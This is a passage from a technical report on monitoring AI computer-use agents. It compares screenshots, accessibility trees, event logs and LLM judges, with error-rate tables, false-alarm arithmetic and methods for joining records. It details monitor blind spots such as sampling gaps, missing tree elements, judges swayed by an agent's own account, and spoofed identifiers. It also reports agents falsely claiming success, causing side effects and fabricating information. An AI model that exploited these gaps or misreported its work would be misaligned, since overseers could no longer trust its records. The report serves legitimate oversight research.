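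A monitor can misread an action that depends on a setting the application doesn't keep on display. Suppose someone has set the customer database to take amounts in thousands. The agent would enter 15 to set a limit of 15,000, and a monitor that didn't know about the setting would record a limit of 15.

St. Amant and Zettlemoyer's *The user interface as an agent environment* explains why these gaps are normal by distinguishing the result of a command from what appears on the display. A user can work out the complete result from the display only in very simple applications, such as a calculator without a memory. In other applications, people find hidden information by scrolling, opening the settings, or pasting to check the clipboard and then undoing the paste. An agent can do the same, but a monitor that shares its screen can't without disturbing the agent's work, so the monitor usually has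 to wait for the agent to bring the information into view.

A web page can contain information that the screen doesn't show. The browser keeps a structured list of the page's elements, called the DOM, which may include an account's internal identifier in a hidden field. The A11y-CUA recorder reads the DOM with a browser extension because, according to Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, the operating system's interfaces cover only outer parts of the browser, such as tabs and the address bar. The extension records what users type into fields, but it takes a snapshot of the whole page only when the page loads or its address changes. If the customer database saved the limit without a page load or an address change, the confirmation might not be in any snapshot.

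### How many elements have names?

Cheikes and Gertner expected accessibility services in operating systems to replace specialised tools like theirs. Those services now exist, but each application's developers decide how much information to supply. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, measured how much developers had supplied in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. They counted buttons, images, text fields and other elements that needed a description because they displayed no text of their own.

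| Elements needing a description | Described in the 2017 collection | Described in the 2024 collection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Input controls | 2.20% | 27.21% |

Input controls, which include text fields, checkboxes and switches, had the lowest coverage in both collections. In the newer collection, their coverage rises to 30.99% if a hint inside the field, such as "Enter amount", counts as a name. These controls matter most for the credit limit, because the agent enters the new limit in one of them.

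The percentages are lower bounds, because the researchers couldn't separate meaningful images from decorative ones that need no description. A screen reader may also find a name in a nearby label. But the count excludes elements that already display text, such as a credit-limit field containing 10,000, even if the tree has the number but not the field's name.

The figures show that missing descriptions are common enough for a monitor to need a second source. The gap between the two collections doesn't show how much Android applications improved, because the collections contain different applications and came from different recording methods. The figures also don't give a rate for desktop business software.

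Some elements are missing from the tree. *ScaleCUA* (2025), a paper on collecting screen data to train agents, reports that several built-in macOS utilities, including System Settings, draw controls that don't appear in the tree. The researchers recovered these controls by running an image-recognition program on screenshots. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents for blind computer users, cautions that a web page's tree or DOM may be incomplete or out of date, and that completeness can differ between operating systems.

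Long lists cause another gap. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an application may leave items out of the tree until it draws them. If a list has 3,000 customers and the window has room for 25, the tree might contain only the 25 on screen. A monitor that saved the tree once would have no record of the customers the agent scrolled to afterwards.

### Screenshots and the moments between them

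Pixels are available from any application with a display, even one that supplies no accessibility data. An early system by St. Amant and Zettlemoyer used image processing to find buttons, menus and text on the screen, and controlled an unmodified copy of Adobe Illustrator by generating mouse and keyboard input. A monitoring program can now extract text with optical character recognition (OCR), or give a screenshot to a language model that accepts images. The next section covers how often these methods misread the screen.

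A screenshot of the customer form could show the account number, the label "Credit limit", the figure 15,000 and a message that the database had saved it, as well as the late-payment chart that WOSIT would have missed. But it lacks some facts that the tree can supply, such as whether a button is enabled or which field will receive the next keystroke. It also excludes anything behind another window.

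Timing matters as much as content. Suppose the monitor takes a screenshot every 2 seconds, and the database displays "Limit exceeds your authority" for half a second before returning to the form. If the message can appear at any point between two screenshots, the chance of capturing it is:

```
time on screen / time between screenshots = 0.5 / 2 = 25%
```

The monitor would miss three out of four such messages. If the agent tried ten increases and the database rejected them all, the monitor would capture two or three of the rejections on average, with about a 6% chance of capturing none. Any message that stayed up for at least 2 seconds would appear in a screenshot.

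The 25% figure doesn't apply when the screenshots are timed from the agent's actions. Suppose the agent's software takes one exactly a second after each click, and the refusal always appears immediately and disappears after half a second. The software would miss every refusal. Taking a screenshot a quarter of a second after each click would capture them all, but that might be too early to catch the refusal in a slower application.

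Castelli and colleagues examined this trade-off when designing software to learn from people's work. Capturing the screen at fixed intervals either uses a lot of computing power or risks missing information. They considered delaying each action until the recorder had captured the screen, but this would make the computer slow to use. Waiting until the screen stopped changing after an action would give a clear picture of the finished form, but would miss any message that disappeared before then. They favoured a mixture of these methods, capturing the screen when a window opened, many elements changed or the user acted.

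Continuous video avoids most of the sampling loss. At 30 frames a second, a half-second message would appear in about 15 frames. The monitor would still have to find those frames among the 864,000 in an eight-hour recording, so knowing the time of each click would help.

### Combining the sources

The three sources complement each other in the credit limit example:

| Question | Clicks and keys | Accessibility tree or web page | Pixels |
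|---|---|---|---|
| Which customer? | not shown | shown if the account number is in the tree | shown if the account number is visible |
| Which field? | only a position | shown if the field has a name | shown if the field has a visible label |
| What was the old limit? | not shown | shown if captured before the change | shown if captured before the change |
| What did the agent enter? | shown if it typed the figure | shown if captured before the form closed | shown if captured before the form closed |
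| Did it first type 50,000 and erase it? | yes | only if captured in between | only if captured in between |
| Did the database accept the change? | not shown | a confirmation, if the tree includes it | a confirmation, if a screenshot includes it |

The A11y-CUA recorder collects all three and puts them on one timeline. It records screen video continuously, but saves a new copy of the accessibility tree only when the user moves to another window, or when the tree has changed and at least 15 seconds have passed. If the agent typed 50,000 and corrected it to 15,000 within that time, the saved tree might contain only 15,000, but the keystrokes and the video would include 50,000.

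Tactile, a set of tools that lets agents operate desktop applications, uses accessibility data first, turns to OCR when visible text is more reliable, and uses the image itself for canvases, remote desktops and unlabelled icons (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026, *TACTILE*). They give this order because accessibility trees can be "incomplete, noisy, stale, or misleading". For example, a stale tree might still contain 10,000 after the value in the form has changed to 15,000.

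Tactile labels each possible target with the source of its information. If OCR finds the word "Save" in the same place as a button in the tree, Tactile can combine the two. After an action, it checks for evidence of a result, such as a changed value or a closed window, and also records when that evidence is weak. Its logs include the candidate targets and the one the agent chose, so an investigator could tell whether the agent picked the wrong field or picked the right one and failed to change it. However, these logs are part of the agent trace, so an outside monitor would need the agent's operator to keep and share them.

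Liu and colleagues tested Tactile with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on macOS tasks. Tactile raised Codex's success rate from 45.22% to 55.26% when the important elements had useful accessibility data, and from 27.78% to 33.33% when that data was missing or unreliable. The test measured how well an agent completed tasks, not how well a monitor could reconstruct them. Still, the results suggest that the combined description contains information Codex otherwise lacked, and that poor accessibility data remains a handicap even with OCR and images as substitutes.

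Hybrid Computer Use, a system from researchers at Microsoft and two Chinese universities, lets a model choose between code, accessibility commands and the screen. After an accessibility command, the system normally returns a list of what changed. For the credit limit, the list could include the field's old and new contents. Wang and colleagues point out that on Linux, an action reported as invoked through the accessibility interface may not have had its intended effect. Their system can therefore wait for a particular change, such as a ticked checkbox, before continuing. It also distinguishes input that definitely never reached the application from input that may have arrived but whose effect is unknown.

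A screenshot can correct the accessibility data. In one recorded task, the list of changes lacked a value that the agent had entered, but a screenshot showed it. The agent then went back to using accessibility commands.

The choice of model also affects what a monitor can record. When GPT-5.4 used the system's desktop tools, 80% of its calls went through the accessibility interface. Claude Opus 5.5 used screenshots, mouse and keyboard for 94% of its calls. An accessibility command can operate a button without a click, so a recorder that used only keyboard and mouse hooks would probably capture much more of Claude's work than of GPT's if both models changed the same credit limit.

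Screenshots alone are the most consistent source across devices. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, and gave them only screenshots in the main experiments because accessibility data can be incomplete or unavailable. But it checked saved files and application databases to decide whether an agent had succeeded. A document can look finished on the screen even though the exported file is wrong.

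The same problem affects the credit-limit form. After the agent types 15,000, the figure is on the screen whether or not the database has saved it. Reopening the account would be a better check, because the form would have to load the limit again. Shen and colleagues could inspect the stored result directly because they controlled the test environment, and they had written the applications for 180 of their 300 tasks. A monitor of third-party software often lacks that access.

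### From recordings to business events

Robotic process mining is a field of research that looks for routines in recordings of people's work on a computer, usually so that a company can automate them. Suppose an agent spends a morning raising the credit limits of six customers and emailing each of them. Turning the recording into business events would typically involve four steps:

1. Remove events that don't affect the work, such as scrolling or moving a window.
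2. Combine clicks and keystrokes into actions, such as "credit limit changed" and "message sent".
3. Divide the actions into cases, with one case for each customer.
4. Compare the cases to find the sequence that they share.

The second step depends on how the recorder collects its data. According to Castelli and colleagues, it can either record simple input and interpret it later, or collect a description of the event from each element, in terms specific to that element. They found the first approach better for a varied environment like Windows and the second better for a program with a small, well-defined set of elements. To show why interpreting input is difficult, they give the example of a double click, which starts a program when made on an icon but enlarges a window when made on its title bar.

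The actions are easy to divide into cases if the agent finishes with one customer before starting on the next. If it changes all six limits first and then sends six emails, the program has to match each email to an account. The form has the account number, but the email may have only the customer's name or address.

Even a correct list of cases doesn't show why the agent chose those six customers. Castelli and colleagues observed that decisions that depend on what is on the screen are hard to discover from a record of actions alone. So their program Sheepdog, which learned technical-support procedures from experts' demonstrations, stored the screen's contents with each action. It aligned several demonstrations and looked for screen features that predicted the next step.

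With Sheepdog's approach, a program might notice that all six customers had paid on time, but they might also all be in the same city, and six cases wouldn't show which fact had mattered. Castelli and colleagues warn that when a recorder captures the whole screen, irrelevant details can appear to predict a user's decisions. The real reason may not have been on the screen at all. If the employee gave the agent a list of six names in its instructions, the recording would show which customers were chosen but not where the choice came from. A program could find a perfectly regular routine without any evidence that the company had authorised it.

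### What a recording costs and exposes

The main advantage of recording the screen is that it works with a wide range of software, including programs whose makers closed years ago and remote desktops that send only pictures. It can also show what the agent viewed, which many event logs omit. If the agent opened forty other customers' accounts before it found the right one, frequent screenshots would probably include most of them.

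This coverage takes far more storage than an event log. The A11y-CUA recordings contain 158,325 events in 40.4 hours, or about one a second. At that rate, an eight-hour day would produce around 31,000 events, or about 31 megabytes at a kilobyte each. A screenshot every 2 seconds would add 14,400 images, or 7.2 gigabytes at half a megabyte each. Capturing every message that appears for only half a second would require four times as many images, or 28.8 gigabytes for one agent on one day. The company could save space by keeping only images that differ from the previous one, since a form often stays unchanged while the agent waits for its model.

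Privacy is harder to manage because a screen recording includes whatever is on display. While the agent emails the customer, a screenshot might show the subject lines of other messages in the employee's inbox. A keyboard hook can record a password even when the form displays only dots. The recording is useful to an investigator because it shows the forty accounts, but it is also a new file of forty customers' details that the company has to protect and eventually delete.

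Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues took precautions that suit a study. Participants worked on the research team's laptops instead of their own, partly to protect their privacy, and the published data leaves out microphone recordings. The recorder also closed most other applications before each task, which a company can't do to an employee every time an agent starts work.

Recording less of the screen would expose less information but could also lose evidence. Castelli and colleagues considered capturing only the element the user was working with, but advised against it because it risked losing relevant information. In the credit-limit form, that method would keep the figure 15,000 but could lose the customer's name and the refusal message at the top of the window. Capturing the whole active window would keep all three and leave out the inbox behind it.

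A company can avoid some of this conflict by giving the agent a separate desktop, such as a virtual machine, and recording only there. The employee's messages and passwords would then stay out of the recording unless the agent opened them. The recording would still include customers' details, so the company would need to restrict who can view the images and decide how long to keep them. Deleting the images after a few days would protect customers, but the finance department might not ask about a credit limit until several weeks later, when there would be no images left to check.

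## How often is an agent's action misjudged from the records?

Researchers who train and test agents have to decide which of thousands of task attempts succeeded. Human review is slow, so they often have a language model judge each attempt from a record of it, such as screenshots, accessibility trees or a list of the agent's actions. To measure the model's errors, they compare its verdicts with a more reliable reference, either human review or a program that checks the application's final state. For the credit limit, that program would read account 4471 in the database after the agent had finished and pass the attempt if the limit was 15,000. These comparisons are the closest available measurement of how often a monitor would misread a record.

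A judge can approve a failed attempt, such as one where the agent typed 15,000 but never pressed Save, or reject a successful one. Each kind of error needs its own rate because judges that make fewer errors of one kind often make more of the other.

### How often judges approve failed work

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 attempts by agents built on four language models, at tasks ranging from online shopping to IT administration. They had six experts label the attempts, then tested 12 automated judges on 1,106 of them. Most of the judges received the agent's actions and stated reasoning, along with the last screenshot or the last accessibility tree. When a judge marked an attempt as successful, it was right no more than 70% of the time. The best judge on this measure, based on GPT-4o, recognised 83% of the successful attempts, and its published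 scores imply that it also approved about 13% of the failed ones. Failures outnumbered successes by nearly three to one, so 30% of its approvals were wrong.

Many of the errors began with the agent's own account. In one task, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then said it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and approved the attempt. In another, a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put the cereal in the cart, but the judge concluded that the agent had bought it.

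*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebJudge, a judge that ignores the agent's final answer because agents often made false statements there. WebJudge identifies what the task requires, then judges the attempt from the relevant screenshots and the list of actions. The researchers ran six agents on 300 tasks across 136 real websites, and at least two people labelled each attempt. WebJudge matched the human labels 85.7% of the time. A judge that used only the last screenshot and the actions matched them 79.5% of the time, and one that used all the screenshots and the final answer, but no action list, matched them 78.7% of the time. The judges' instructions also differed, so their inputs may not explain the whole gap. But the judge with only the last screenshot did especially badly on OpenAI's Operator, whose attempts often ran to more than 100 screenshots.

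Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, tested WebJudge and the judge from an earlier benchmark, WebVoyager, against their own Universal Verifier. It writes a list of criteria for each task and selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. In the table, the first figure in each cell comes from 140 attempts that the researchers' in-house experts labelled, and the second from 106 attempts that outside annotators labelled:

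| Judge and model | Failed attempts approved | Successful attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The newer model made both older judges stricter, so they approved fewer failures but rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier approved very few failures but still rejected almost a third of the successes. Its 8% figure is a better guide than its 1% figure, because the 1% comes from the 140 in-house attempts that the researchers used to develop it.

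WebJudge's results also show that an error rate from one evaluation can be a poor guide to another. Using o4-mini both times, it agreed with people 85.7% of the time in its developers' evaluation but only 64% of the time on the 106 outside attempts, although both sets of tasks came from the same benchmark. The agent, the annotators and their guidelines were different. A company that wants to know how often a judge will misread its own agent's work would have to label a sample of that work.

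### The same judge with different records

Comparisons between judges mix the effect of the record with the effect of the judge's design. To measure what a record adds, researchers have to keep the judge the same and change only what it receives. Lù and colleagues did this with a judge based on GPT-4o mini, a small model. In every version, the judge received the agent's actions and reasoning:

| Additional record | Approvals that were right | Successes recognised |
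|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Last accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Last screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

The screenshot made approvals slightly more reliable, while the tree helped the judge recognise many more successes. Approvals were less reliable with both than with the screenshot alone, which Lù and colleagues attribute to distraction. That difference is only 2.4 percentage points for one small model, so it may not hold for others. Even the judge in the first row had the agent's reasoning, which an outside monitor usually wouldn't have.

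Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, made a similar comparison with a more active judge. Their system, VeriCUA, draws up a list of requirements and then chooses what to inspect. With recorded attempts, it can zoom in on a screenshot or search a saved accessibility tree. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, it falls back on a first impression that it formed from the last few screenshots and the agent's actions and reasoning. On website tasks, the results were:

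| Record | Verdicts that were right | Attempts the evidence settled |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 80.0% | 33% |
| Screenshots and trees | 80.0% | 75% |
| Trees | 76.7% | 85% |

Adding accessibility trees to the screenshots let VeriCUA decide more than twice as many attempts from evidence, but its verdicts were no more accurate overall. It reached conclusions most often, and was wrong most often, when it had only the trees. This is consistent with the gaps in accessibility data described in section 5, since a judge can find a seemingly clear answer in a tree that omits the relevant element.

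Two cases show why neither record is enough alone. In one attempt, the final screen showed cheap shoes, but the tree showed that the agent was on a search results page, not the category page the user wanted, and that some prices were above the limit. In another, every judge that relied on the finished export approved a piece of desktop work, but VeriCUA checked a preview image in the recording and found the text at the top instead of in the centre.

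The largest gain came from access to stored data. Sun and colleagues ran an agent on Android applications, saved the state of the device afterwards, and let VeriCUA inspect it. One version of VeriCUA could use only the screen, while the other could also read files and query the applications' databases. The published percentages correspond to 74 attempts, of which 33 succeeded. The screen-only version recognised 19 of the 33 successes, and the version with stored data recognised 29. Each version wrongly approved 3 of the 41 failures.

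Stored data therefore helped VeriCUA confirm good work but did not help it catch bad work. From the screen alone, it could reach a verdict on only 45% of the attempts, and the researchers counted the rest as rejections. With stored data, it could reach a verdict on 82%. In one case, an agent had put songs in a playback queue in the right order, but only the application's database showed this. A monitor that couldn't read the customer database would similarly be unable to confirm many correct limit changes.

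This comparison may overstate the benefit for two reasons. The reference was a program that checked the final state, and VeriCUA could read every store the program could, so the two shared an unusual amount of evidence. VeriCUA also had full administrative access to the device, which a monitor of third-party software rarely has.

A judge with access to an application's data can still look in the wrong place. Sun and colleagues also tested a method in which a model writes one script per task to check the result. On scientific software, those scripts approved 21.7% of failed attempts, not much better than the 24.8% approved by a model that saw only the last screenshot. Some scripts queried the wrong location because the model hadn't first examined how the application stored its data. VeriCUA, which examined the storage first, approved 5.4% of failed attempts. *AJ-Bench* (2026), which tested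 judges on 516 attempts at 155 tasks, likewise found that judges acting as agents consistently outperformed ordinary language-model judges.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) is closer to what a monitor does, because its judges looked for harm. The researchers varied only whether a judge saw the record of the agent's actions or the state the agent left behind. Each judge missed harms that the other found. A judge given both kinds of evidence stopped checking the state once it had an account of what had happened, so the researchers recommend running two separate judges and combining their findings. They also found that the wording of the action record could influence a judge. An agent that misread 12,500 as 15,000 might write "limit raised as requested" in its record, and a judge that started with the database and the employee's instruction would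 have a better chance of noticing the mistake.

### When the reference is wrong

Programs that check the final state can be too rigid. Lù and colleagues compared the benchmarks' official checks with their experts' labels and found that the checks had rejected 44% of the attempts the experts labeled successful. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the check rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name. On one benchmark, the checks also ranked an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL above one based on GPT-4o, while the experts ranked the GPT-4o agent higher.

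Some apparent errors by judges are therefore errors in the official result. Sun and colleagues estimate that the official check was wrong in about 18 of the 28 cases where VeriCUA appeared to have approved failed desktop work. They also had a model from a different family review 81 recorded attempts where VeriCUA and the official result disagreed. Its verdicts matched VeriCUA's in 51 cases and the official result in 20, and were uncertain in 10. The model saw only the agent's actions and reasoning and up to ten screenshots, so its verdicts can help choose which cases to recheck but don't settle them.

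People aren't a perfect reference either. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had labelled successful and, using stricter guidelines of their own, disagreed with 8 of the labels. Their outside annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts after seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. The annotators had probably missed some failures, though a few may have deferred to the verifier. Because the human labels are this uncertain, a difference of two or three percentage points between judges is weak evidence that one is more accurate.

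### A finished task can include unwanted actions

Most of these studies measure whether the agent completed its task, but a monitor usually needs to know whether it did anything unwanted. Shen and colleagues define success in their benchmark as R(τ) = g(s_T), where τ is the whole attempt, s_T is the final state, and g is the program that checks it. An earlier action affects the score only if its effects remain in the final state. An agent that looked through forty other customers' accounts, or set the limit to 50,000 for a minute before correcting it, would get full marks. An agent that also raised the limit on account 4472 would get full marks too, if the program checked only account 4471.

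VeriCUA has a similar limitation by design, since its model is instructed to write requirements about the final state, not the procedure. The requirements must include exact counts, which exposed an agent that had recorded three video clips when the user wanted one. Checking counts can reveal extra copies of what the user requested, but not unrelated changes elsewhere.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) scores unwanted changes separately. For tasks with email, calendar and ticket tools, the researchers specify which changes the user has authorised. A program then extracts every change from the agent's tool calls and removes the authorised ones:

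```
CD(τ) = W(τ) \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)
```

W(τ) is the set of changes the agent made, the two A terms are the changes the user authorised explicitly or by implication, and CD(τ) is the collateral damage that remains. In the running example, W might contain the new limit for account 4471, the email to the customer and a new limit for account 4472. The employee authorised the first two, so only the change to account 4472 would count as collateral damage. The method needs a complete list of changes, so it would miss side effects inside the database, such as the released order in section 4. It also doesn't count reads.

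Other unwanted behaviour leaves a good result, as when an agent might invent a reason for the increase because the form required one. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes how to produce training data for computer-use agents, notes that checks of correctness and efficiency miss agents that fabricate information they should have asked the user for. Its developers added a check for "critical points", where an agent should stop and consult the user, and discarded attempts in which the agent continued past one without approval.

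Judges detected side effects poorly in the few available measurements. The experts in *AgentRewardBench* also marked attempts in which the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended effects. The published figures imply that they marked 72 of the 1,106 attempts, or 6.5%, so a judge that flagged attempts at random would be right about 6.5% of the time. The GPT-4o judge with the accessibility tree found 66 of the 72, but it flagged roughly 860 attempts, and only 7.7% of its flags were right. Judges based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet were right in 14% of their flags, but found fewer than half of the cases.

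Changing the record didn't solve the problem. The GPT-4o mini judge found 71% of the side effects with the accessibility tree and 32% with the screenshot, but about 7% of its flags were right in both cases. With the tree, it mainly flagged more attempts. The question may be part of the difficulty, because reasonable people can disagree about which unnecessary actions "could" cause harm. Newer judges may do better. The Universal Verifier checks for unrequested side effects, such as an added warranty, in a separate step, but the error rates in the table above are for its overall verdict, not for that step.

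### Why most alarms about rare problems are false

Unwanted actions are probably much rarer in ordinary office work than failures are in these benchmarks. Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are unwanted, and that a judge is right 90% of the time about both wanted and unwanted actions. For 10,000 actions, it would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
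| Wanted actions | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the judge would have to raise false alarms on no more than 0.9% of wanted actions while catching 90% of unwanted ones. The absence of an alarm would be more informative, since only about one in 900 of the actions the judge passed would be unwanted.

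A judge designed to select training data can be especially unsuited to raising alarms. Developers accept a high rate of wrong rejections because they would rather discard some good attempts than let an agent learn from bad ones. When the judge is used as a monitor, each wrong rejection is a false alarm. If 1% of attempts had failed and the Universal Verifier kept the error rates it had on the 106 outside attempts, only about 3% of its rejections would be correct.

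Requiring two judges to agree before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but causes the monitor to miss more unwanted actions. If each judge were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, 45% of alarms would be correct, but the monitor would miss 19 of the 100 unwanted actions, compared with 10 for a single judge. If an alarm from either judge were enough, the monitor would miss only one unwanted action, but 95% of the alarms would be false. Two judges that both read the agent's explanation would probably share many errors, so adding the second would help less than this calculation suggests.

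A company can also choose which actions to check. If the finance department sent only unusually large increases to the 90% judge, and 10% of those were unwanted, half the alarms would be correct. The department would need other ways to detect mistakes in small increases.

### Records without a comparable measurement

The controlled comparisons cover screenshots, accessibility trees, lists of the agent's actions, and stored files and databases. Lù, Xue, Rosset, Sun and their colleagues didn't give a judge the application's own event log, so their results don't show how many errors the detailed log entry in section 2 would prevent, or how much worse the sparse one would be. The databases that VeriCUA queried are a poor substitute for that log because they may hold only the current limit.

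The evidence on scripting interfaces has a similar gap. *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses tool calls to calculate the correct answer, but it doesn't measure how often a monitor that sees only a gateway's copy of the calls would reach that answer. These studies also don't test judgments made from raw clicks and keystrokes, because their action lists come from the agent's software and often name the element the agent meant to use. The next section covers separate research on reconstructing attacks from operating-system records.

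None of these tests covers attribution. In every attempt, the researchers already knew that an agent had done the work and what its user had asked for. The finance department may have to work out both before it can decide whether the change to 15,000 was a mistake. A suitable test would have people and agents change credit limits in the same database, include some unauthorised changes, and give the same judge the event log, the copied calls and the screen recording one at a time.

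## How can records from several applications be joined into one account?

When the agent has finished the employee's task, the evidence is in three places. The customer database has an entry for the new limit, the spreadsheet service has one for a new file, and the mail service has one for a message. In fairly detailed logs, the entries might look like this:

| Log | Time | User | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
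| Database | 14:02:11 | the employee | limit of account 4471 changed from 10,000 to 15,000 |
| Spreadsheet service | 14:02:24 | the employee | file "new terms 4471" created |
| Mail service | 14:02:36 | the employee | message with one attachment sent to the customer's address |

A reader who saw these lines together would guess that they belong to one task, but they are in three companies' logs, among thousands of other entries, and none refers to another. A monitor can join them easily if all three contain the same identifier. Otherwise, it has to compare the user, customer, file and time in each entry.

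### Identifiers that travel with a request

A correlation identifier is a string that the agent's software creates at the start of a task and sends with every request for that task. If each application copies the string into its log, a monitor can find all the entries for that task with one search, even if the applications' clocks differ or the agent was working for several customers at once.

Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes the identifiers in the log of an agent that investigates faults in cloud systems. All the events that follow from one request share a TraceId. Each operation also has its own SpanId, and a ParentSpanId that points to the operation that started it. A CallId pairs the start of a tool call with its end. With shortened identifiers, the credit-limit task might look like this:

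| Event | TraceId | SpanId | ParentSpanId |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | 7c1e | a1 | none |
| Change of limit | 7c1e | b2 | a1 |
| Creation of the spreadsheet | 7c1e | c3 | a1 |
| Sending of the email | 7c1e | d4 | a1 |

The last column preserves the link between a task and its parts, which Kosbie and Myers wanted application developers to record in the 1990s.

Microsoft can do this because its own software writes all the events. With third-party applications, several programs have to pass the identifier along. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent's software send a trace identifier with a tool call, but the tool's server then has to pass it to the database, and the database has to write it to its log. If the mail service doesn't record the identifier, the email will be missing from the joined account. An agent that fills in a form on the screen usually has nowhere to put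 an identifier.

A shared identifier also doesn't prove that two actions belong together. The agent's software chooses the identifier, whereas the company's authorization server issues delegated tokens. Faulty software could use one identifier for two tasks, and a malicious agent could copy the identifier of somebody else's task.

Records are harder to join when work passes through several agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent in the middle may discard or summarise the task that a person approved, so the last agent acts without a record of that task. The logs of every agent in between must also survive until somebody investigates. The paper cites a 2026 survey by the company Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their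 systems.

### How many wrong matches to expect

If two entries don't share an identifier, a monitor can look for other details they have in common. The number 4471 is in both the database entry and the file's name. The customer's address leads to the same account, as long as the customer hasn't changed it since. If those details are missing, the monitor may have only the times of the entries to match them by.

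Suppose the monitor wants to find the email that belongs to the change of limit, and it accepts any similar message within a time δ before or after the change. The window is 2δ long. If the company sends such messages at an average rate of λ, the expected number of unrelated messages in the window is:

```
expected rival matches = 2δλ
```

With δ = 30 seconds and λ = 4 messages a minute, the window contains on average 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4 unrelated messages, so the right email would be one of about five candidates. If the unrelated messages arrive independently, there is only about a 2% chance that the window contains none. A monitor that picked a candidate at random would be right about a quarter of the time.

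Cutting δ to one second would reduce the expected number of rivals to 0.13, but it would also exclude the correct email, which the agent sent 25 seconds after the change. The monitor might then find a single rival and accept it with confidence. The window has to allow for the delay between the two actions, clock errors and rounding. If a log records times only to the minute, as the sparse log in section 2 does, a one-second window is meaningless.

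Reducing λ is safer. If the monitor considers only messages from the employee's account, and the employee sends six an hour, the expected number of rivals falls from 4 to 0.1 with the same 30-second margin. But if an agent emails 500 customers from that account at one message a second, the window around each change would contain about 60 rivals. The monitor would then need the customer's address to find the right message.

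### What the operating system adds

When several programs run on a computer that the monitor controls, the operating system can supply direct links between them. It can show which process started another, which files a process read or wrote, and which network connections it opened. For example, the records might show that a spreadsheet program used by the agent wrote the file "new terms 4471", and that a mail program then read the same file and connected to the mail server. The file links the two programs, so the monitor doesn't have to rely on the events being close in time.

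These records can't identify the business operation, because programs ask the operating system only for general services. *Interposition Agents* (Jones, 1993) presented a toolkit for inserting code between programs and the operating system. (The "agents" are the inserted pieces of code.) Jones observed that the many calls in a version of Unix dealt with a fairly small set of things, including files, directories, processes, network sockets, devices, users and permissions. Credit limits aren't in that set, so when the database program saves the new limit, the operating system receives only some bytes to write to a certain file. Only the database program has the information needed to interpret those bytes.

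Operating-system records also suggest too many links, a problem security researchers call dependency explosion. A mail program that has been open all day might read 200 files and send 80 messages. The operating system's records don't show which file went into which message, so a cautious investigator has to treat every file the program read before sending a message as a possible source for that message.

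### Adding the applications' own log messages

*OmegaLog* (Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues, 2020) shows why an investigator may need both application logs and operating system records. In its example, someone steals data from an online shop through a malicious database query. The database's log contains the query but not the visitor's network address. Visitors' addresses are in the web server's log, which doesn't include the query. The operating system's records connect the two programs, but tracing back from the database's file produces thousands of possible sources.

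Their system, OmegaLog, joins the records in three stages:

1. Before any incident, it analyses each program's code to find the messages that the program can log and the order in which they can appear.
2. While the program runs, it intercepts each log message, adds the time and the identifier of the process that wrote it, and stores it with the operating system's records.
3. During an investigation, it uses the expected order of the messages to divide the program's activity into units, such as one visitor's request.

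For example, if a mail server logged "connection opened" and "connection closed" around each message, OmegaLog could attribute the file reads between those two entries to that message rather than to the whole day's mail.

Hassan and colleagues tested OmegaLog on 18 applications and found that it slowed them by 4% on average. OmegaLog recovered at least 90% of the logging statements in 14 of them, but only 31% in the download tool wget. In one scenario, a sensitive file had left a company through a file server. The operating system's records showed that someone had accessed the file, but not in which session. OmegaLog narrowed the activity to one session and supplied its network address and user name. Those details would identify the credentials, though an agent could have been using them. The researchers checked the results of three attack scenarios by hand, but didn't measure how often OmegaLog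 joins records wrongly in everyday use.

OmegaLog depends on developers having written useful log messages. Of the 79 applications the researchers surveyed, 15 logged nothing suitable. Those 15 included 12 of the 17 programs with graphical interfaces, and none of the four PDF readers logged the opening of a file. Agents that work through the screen are especially likely to use graphical programs like these. OmegaLog also has to run on the same computer as the application, so a customer couldn't use it on a database that another company hosts.

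### Adding clicks and windows

*UISCOPE* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to divide up the activity of desktop programs that log little. The system collects interface events, such as button presses, through Windows' accessibility interface and combines them with system events from Windows' built-in tracing facility. It generally attributes each system event to the latest interface event in the same program. If someone presses Send and the mail program opens a connection, UIScope attributes the connection to the Send button.

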